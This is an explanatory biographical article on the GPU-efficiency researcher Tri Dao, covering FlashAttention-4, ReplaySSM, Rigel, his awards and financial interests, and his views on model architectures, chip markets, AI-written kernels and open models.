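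Zadouri and colleagues measured up to 1,613 trillion operations a second. That was up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, Nvidia's library, and 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a simpler language for writing kernels. In their abstract in the program of MLSys, a conference on machine learning and systems, they reported 1,605 trillion and 2.4 times. These are best cases for attention alone, and whole models gain less. Part of the advantage may be short-lived, because Nvidia's B300 computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200.

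The code for FlashAttention-4 is written in a language embedded in Python and compiles 20 to 30 times faster than with the usual C++ approach. This should make it easier for researchers to try their own variants of attention, which was difficult with the first FlashAttention. FlashAttention-4 has six authors from six institutions, including Meta and Nvidia. Dao and Ted Zadouri, one of the three joint first authors, each listed both Princeton and Together AI as affiliations, so the work can't be credited to either post alone.

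### The Dao AI Lab and other work in 2026

At Princeton, Dao leads the Dao AI Lab, which hosts the FlashAttention code. He is not taking new doctoral students for the fall of 2027. His publication list has 18 papers from 2026 alone, compared with 27 from his doctoral years. Most of the 2026 papers are about making models more efficient to train or run, though one is about robots. Dao is now often the last or second-to-last author, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher.

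In September 2026 Dao announced Rigel, a model that combines Mamba and attention layers. It is also a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its weights for each token. According to Dao, Rigel approaches the quality of Llama 3.2, an open model family that Meta released in 2024, with a fraction of the training compute. Llama 3.2 was far behind the best open models by late 2026, so Rigel is mainly evidence about training efficiency.

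The team trained Rigel on A100s, H100s and TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. In October 2026 Dao announced FLAT, a set of open-source kernels for training Mamba-2 and linear attention on TPUs. FlashAttention-2, 3 and 4 were designed for Nvidia chips, and Dao noted that TPU kernels have different bottlenecks.

Another project, ReplaySSM, speeds up text generation in state-space and hybrid models. Developers use state-space layers partly because they are efficient, but these layers can still take up most of the generation time. Dao's blog gives the example of Nemotron-3-Super, a hybrid model from Nvidia. When it handled 256 requests at once on a single B300 GPU, the state-space layers were the slowest part for texts of up to 100,000 tokens. For every new token, the GPU has to load the whole state from main memory, update it and write it back.

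ReplaySSM avoids most of the writing. It stores each token's inputs in a small buffer, computes the output from the old state and the buffer, and updates the state only when the buffer is full. In Mamba-2, for example, the state of one head might be a table of 128 by 128 numbers at 4 bytes each, or about 65.5 kilobytes. Ordinary generation reads and writes this table for each token, moving 131 kilobytes. On most steps, ReplaySSM reads the table but writes only about half a kilobyte of new inputs. It also reads the buffer, which holds about half a kilobyte per stored token. Apart from rounding errors, the output is the same as in ordinary generation.

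The buffer also solves a problem with speculative decoding, in which a program guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks all the guesses together. A state-space model mixes each guess into its state and can't remove the wrong ones, whereas a Transformer can ignore the data stored for them. The inference program vLLM avoids this problem by saving a separate state for each guessed token, but the extra memory traffic made speculative decoding slower than ordinary generation when many users shared a GPU. With ReplaySSM, the program only has to delete the wrong guesses from the buffer. In tests on large hybrid models, ReplaySSM generated text 1.87 to 1.96 times as fast with speculation and at most 1.43 times as fast without it, both compared with vLLM without speculation.

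Dao also publishes with colleagues at Together AI. *Beat the Long Tail*, a 2026 paper with Liang, Zhang and others, uses speculative decoding to speed up reinforcement learning, training in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from how good they are.

### Honors

In 2025, Dao received an AI2050 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, the funding organization of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt. According to Princeton University, Dao was one of 21 early-career fellows, who receive funding for three years. Dao also became a Google Research Scholar and won a Google ML and Systems Junior Faculty Award that year.

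The fellowship pays for a project that goes beyond Dao's earlier work on efficiency. As Schmidt Sciences' *Tri Dao* explains, AI systems do well where training data is plentiful but struggle in specialized areas of engineering and science. Dao's project is to develop AI that would propose a solution, test it with tools such as compilers and simulators, and learn from the results. The project also includes new model architectures that can take in an entire technical system at once.

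Six other awards are for work Dao did with coauthors. His CV identifies the papers that received the two 2022 awards. *Monarch*, which has ten authors, was a runner-up for the outstanding paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. *FlashAttention* won the best paper award at an ICML workshop on hardware-aware training.

Dao lists the next two prizes under *Awards* without paper titles, but his publication list has only one paper from each conference. Mamba must therefore have won the outstanding paper award at the 2024 Conference on Language Modeling, and *Marconi*, by Rui Pan, Dao and six others, must have received the honorable mention at MLSys 2025. *Marconi* is about prefix caching in hybrid models, which saves computation when several requests begin with the same text.

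The most recent prize, an honorable mention for best paper at MLSys 2026, is harder to match to a paper because Dao does not say which one won it. Together AI lists three papers by Dao at that conference: FlashAttention-4, *Beat the Long Tail* and *Search Your NVFP4 Scales!* No award appears on the conference's page for FlashAttention-4.

FlashAttention also won the first Stanford Open Source Software Prize, in 2024, an award for the code and not the paper.

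As a Stanford undergraduate, Dao joined the university's chapter of Tau Beta Pi, an engineering honor society, in 2015. The next year he received the Sterling Award, which goes to the top 25 graduating seniors in the School of Humanities and Sciences. In 2019, as a doctoral student, he was among the best reviewers at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML.

### Financial interests

Dao's home page lists 15 companies that he advises or has invested in, and he asks readers to assume that he has a financial interest in all of them. In alphabetical order, they are Adaptive ML, Cartesia, Cognition, Core Automation, Dedalus Labs, Etched, Inception Labs, INT21, Morpheus AI, Prime Intellect, Radical Numerics, Sail Research, Sequence AI Holdings, Simile and Thinking Machines. Dao says that he tries to keep the list up to date but that it may sometimes be incomplete.

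Some of these companies have a direct stake in the questions Dao studies. Etched makes AI chips specialized for Transformers. Cartesia, where Albert Gu works, grew out of research on state-space models, the main alternative to Transformers. Its *Real-time multimodal intelligence for every device* says the founders met as doctoral students at Stanford, where they developed these models. Stefano Ermon, one of Dao's two doctoral supervisors at Stanford, co-founded Inception Labs.

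## Public views on architectures, hardware, open models and AI progress

Dao has given his opinions mainly in interviews. He spoke to Imbue and Latent Space in 2023, and to Unsupervised Learning, a podcast from the investment firm Redpoint, in September 2025.

### Architectures

In 2023 Dao doubted that a good language model had to be a Transformer. He told Imbue that a model would do well with lots of compute and data "as long as your model architecture is reasonable and is hardware efficient". He called his own work on recurrent models, which carry a fixed-size summary of earlier input, a "contrarian bet". He thought that in two to three years they might have a chance of "not replacing transformer but augmenting transformer in some settings".

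One reason for the bet was the data that a Transformer stores about earlier tokens, a key and a value for each one in every layer. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, has 32 layers, and each key or value has 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes. Each token therefore takes up

2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.52 MB,

and a text of 4,096 tokens takes about 2.1 GB. A GPU with 80 GB of memory, 13.5 GB of it filled with the model's weights, has room for about 30 such texts. With a recurrent model's fixed-size state, the GPU can process more long texts together. Dao told Latent Space that this could help with bulk jobs, such as working through a company's internal documents, but that nobody had yet shown it at scale.

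A recurrent model's fixed-size summary has to leave things out. A Transformer can retrieve an exact name or number from thousands of words earlier, while a recurrent model may no longer have it. Hybrid models keep some attention layers for this reason. Nvidia, Tencent and others had built such models by 2026, as had Dao with Rigel, so his prediction that Transformers would be augmented came true roughly when he expected.

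His broader claim, that any reasonable architecture would do, is harder to test because "reasonable" is vague. His own research is some evidence against it, because early state-space models were efficient but did worse than Transformers on language until Dao, Gu and others redesigned them.

Dao also told Latent Space that much more capable models would need an architecture with an explicit reasoning module. That forecast has not held up so far. Models have become much better at reasoning mainly through training and through spending more computation on each answer (test-time compute), often by writing out long chains of reasoning first. As far as is publicly known, they have no separate reasoning module.

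In *Model Architecture Design for Modern Hardware*, an April 2025 talk at Harvard's Kempner Institute, Dao made test-time compute central to his case for new architectures, arguing that it had made efficient inference the driver of AI progress. He said a good alternative to attention needs a large state, expressive updates to that state and algorithms that suit the hardware. A larger state and more expressive updates make a model more capable but can slow it down, because the GPU has to move more data and do more arithmetic for every token.

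The question in the September 2025 interview was whether Transformers could reach the level of human experts at a reasonable cost, or whether that would take designs such as mixtures of experts and state-space models. These options overlap, because most mixtures of experts are themselves Transformers. By late 2026, AI had reached expert level in some kinds of work, including parts of Dao's specialty, GPU programming. It is still unclear how cheaply it can do so across many fields.

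### How chips and software favor the dominant design

Dao often thinks about the "hardware lottery", the AI researcher Sara Hooker's term for how a research idea can win because it suits the available chips, even if another idea is better. Dao told Latent Space that software has the same effect. By 2023 engineers had spent six years making Transformers fast, and anyone training one could use their libraries. A researcher who preferred an older recurrent network had to redo much of that work, and the result was usually slower. The faster design attracts more users, which leads chipmakers and programmers to optimize for it, and the gap widens. Dao said he could not scale up some of his own architectures because they ran poorly on existing hardware.

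Dao has also strengthened this feedback loop by tailoring FlashAttention and Mamba-2 to Nvidia's chips. He admitted to "playing both sides", but argued that researchers can compare attention with its alternatives fairly only if someone makes each as efficient as possible.

The loop may explain less than it seems to, however. Engineers put so much work into Transformers partly because Transformers performed well, and hybrid models have since spread on chips that manufacturers had optimized for attention. Still, switching hardware is difficult even for the largest companies. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own chips to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier. Meta's long history of Nvidia-specific development made this harder.

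Dao was unsure how to escape the loop, but thought compilers might help. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, so a good one could make the same code run fast on many chips. He hoped that "in a year or two" compilers would also do much of the kernel fusion that had taken him months to do by hand.

By 2026, AI agents were doing part of this job. *KForge* (2026) uses one agent to write kernels and another to analyze their performance on hardware from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple. On an Nvidia B200, KForge ran an open OpenAI model faster than Nvidia's own inference software, TensorRT-LLM. On an Intel graphics card, it wrote kernels that had no comparable hand-tuned version, as is usually the case for new architectures.

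*AI as a Compiler* (2026) describes an agent that replaces part of the compiler by translating Triton code directly into PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips. A separate program checks that each version runs safely and gives the right results, then times it. Only versions that pass and run faster than before go into the next round.

### Nvidia's market share and the cost of inference

In September 2025 Dao estimated that Nvidia had roughly 90% of the AI chip market and predicted that the market would become more varied within two to three years. He expected chips to specialize as AI work split into three types: interactive chatbots, agents that need very fast responses, and batch processing, where only the total output matters.

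These types of work place different demands on hardware. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs an inference benchmark, describes a trade-off between how quickly each user receives tokens and how many tokens a GPU produces in total. Suppose a model has 80 GB of weights and the GPU reads 8 TB a second. Reading all the weights takes 10 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 100 tokens a second. If 50 users share each read, the GPU can produce up to 5,000 tokens a second in total, at close to a fiftieth of the cost per token. But each user typically waits longer, because the GPU also has to load every user's data and do more arithmetic.

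Some customers will pay for speed. Together AI worked with a voice agent company whose conversations broke down if the first 64 tokens took more than about 100 milliseconds. The company's previous system took 281 milliseconds, and engineers cut this to 77 milliseconds with Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, and a hand-written kernel.

Agents are harder to place in Dao's scheme. In an account of its work with the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI, AMD points out that most steps in an agent's work wait for a software tool rather than a person. AMD therefore optimizes mainly for total output and cost per token, within a limit on overall delay. If most agents work this way, the market for chips with extremely fast responses could be smaller than Dao expected.

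In 2023, Dao gave Latent Space two reasons for caution about new chips. A chip takes perhaps three to five years to design and manufacture, and nobody knows which models will be dominant by then. The chip also needs software that supports the many operations in PyTorch, the framework most researchers use. Dao has financial interests on more than one side of the question, since he has ties to the chipmaker Etched and works for Together AI. Cross (2026), in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*, describes Together AI as backed by Nvidia.

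Dao's forecast runs until between September 2027 and September 2028. By late 2026, Meta was training models on AMD GPUs, and SemiAnalysis was preparing to add results for Google's latest TPU and a new AMD system to its benchmark. This shows that Nvidia has serious competition, but it could still keep most of the market if demand for all AI chips is growing.

In the same interview, Dao estimated that inference had become 100 times cheaper since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and he expected another tenfold fall in price. He credited better use of memory, sparser models, and hardware and software designed to work together.

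A large total saving is plausible because such savings multiply. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the data a GPU reads for them by a factor of four. Sparse models also save arithmetic. Qwen3.5 397B, one of the open models that Together AI offers for fine-tuning, uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion weights for each token, which takes about one twenty-third of the arithmetic of using them all. The saving is smaller when compared with a dense model of equal quality, since a model that used all 397 billion weights would probably perform better.

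Later results from Together AI suggest further savings. The voice agent company's new system was 7.2 times as cost-effective as the old one. Together AI's *AdapTive-LeArning Speculator System (ATLAS)* reports running DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, at four times the baseline speed, using software that keeps learning from the requests it handles. According to Cross, the company's new compiler got up to 3.7 times as many tokens from an AMD MI355X. At the same price per GPU hour, that would cut the cost per token by up to 73%. These results come from different models and baselines, so multiplying them would be misleading.

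Cheaper tokens also don't guarantee cheaper answers. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a model uses ten times as many tokens to reason through a task, the task costs the same. Dao's point about test-time compute implies that many users will spend their savings on more reasoning.

### AI-written GPU kernels

Dao estimated on the Unsupervised Learning podcast that AI tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made him about 1.5 times as productive at optimizing GPU kernels. He said models still failed at complex kernels because expert-level training data was scarce. Few people write such code, and little of it is online.

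Agents had got much better by May 2026, when SyFI, a University of Washington team, won an MLSys contest for AI-written kernels on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Entries were judged on correctness and speed. According to SyFI (2026), coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote every line of the winning entry. Because the contest was for AI-written code, the win did not show that agents could beat the best human programmers.

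Together AI made a more direct comparison in November 2026, testing its agents against its own hand-written megakernels. A megakernel runs an entire model as one program. Normally a model runs as dozens or hundreds of kernels, and each must wait for the previous one to finish completely. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (2025) gives the example of a kernel with 512 pieces of work on a B200, which has 148 processors. After three full rounds, only 68 pieces remain, so 80 processors sit idle. In a megakernel, those processors can start on the next operation.

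Hazy Research wrote its first whole-model megakernel to run Llama-3.2-1B on one text at a time. According to its *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025), popular inference programs used only about half of an H100's memory bandwidth in that setting.

Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* reports that the agents' code ran Llama-3.2-1B on a B200 at 2,118 tokens a second, 28% faster than the hand-written megakernel's 1,649. These speeds are consistent with generating one text at a time. In that case, the GPU has to read all of the model's weights, about 2.5 GB, for each token. The agents' code would then read about 5.2 terabytes a second, or 65% of the B200's maximum, compared with 51% for the hand-written version.

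The agents found a substantial improvement that experts had missed, but they were speeding up a known calculation on a small model from 2024, in a setting where the main task is to keep data moving. The test does not show whether agents could invent a new algorithm as useful as FlashAttention.

The agents are part of Together Compiler, which the company launched on November 4. Together AI credits its research post on the compiler to Reyna Abhyankar, Dylan Lim and Simran Arora, not to Dao. Cross says the agents test hundreds of candidate kernels in one run and are meant to do overnight what used to take experts weeks. Engineers must approve every change before it goes into production.

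*Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) discusses experiments that bear on Dao's explanation that models lacked expert data. The developers gave the agents expert help, but access to a collection of reference knowledge reduced the speedup they achieved in the same amount of time by 25% to 31%. Strategies written by experts did worse than a prompt that only told the agents to make the model's forward pass as fast as possible. Specially built research tools also hindered the agents, which spent up to 43% of their actions working out how to use them.

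A likely reason is that kernels are easy to check. An agent can run its code, compare the output with the correct answer, measure the run time and try again, so it depends less on human examples. But these experiments tested the effect of helping models that were already trained. More expert code in the training data may well be one reason the 2026 models were so much better than those Dao used in 2025.

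Dao had earlier expressed hope for compilers. Barber, an engineer at Meta, thought agents would take over some of the compilers' work, but that tools for checking programs and narrowing the search for faster ones would remain useful. He was reluctant to predict which approach would win because agents were changing so quickly.

### Open models

Dao made his case for open models on the Latent Space podcast in July 2023, the week Meta released Llama 2. Llama 2's license let most businesses use the model commercially, unlike the first Llama's. Dao expected many companies to adapt Llama 2 to their own data and run it themselves. He said customers understand less about what a closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google does and how it changes. He objected to "a concentration of decision-making power in the hands of a few companies". He also saw an advantage in letting outsiders improve open models.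 They had already found simple ways to extend the first Llama's context limit from about 2,000 tokens to 8,000.

Open weights are a limited remedy for concentrated power. Dao acknowledged that training Llama 2 had cost millions of dollars, and probably much more counting failed attempts. Only well-funded organizations can make such models, and they can stop releasing them. Running a large model is expensive too. Even with 4-bit weights, Qwen3.5 397B needs about 200 GB of memory, so most users have to rent hardware or pay a company such as Together AI to run it.

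There are now more open models to choose from. In late 2026, Together AI's *Polymorphic Inference* page listed open models from Meta, Google, Mistral, several Chinese developers and OpenAI, which Dao had used three years earlier as an example of a closed-model company.

Dao thought companies should release their training data as well, but saw several obstacles. Publishing data can cause legal problems and attracts less attention than publishing a model. Companies also pay people to write and label examples for fine-tuning, and may see the results as a competitive advantage. He suggested that volunteers could build datasets the way they build Wikipedia, and improve models the way programmers improve Linux. He didn't know how to create the right incentives for this.

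Together AI has released large datasets, including RedPajama-V2, which contains more than 30 trillion tokens. Contrary Research, which covers private technology companies, counted 1.2 million downloads of it in November 2023. Such datasets help with the first stage of training, but fine-tuning data is expensive and harder to replace.

Critics of open models also worry about misuse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Dao's interviews do not address AI safety, alignment or regulation.
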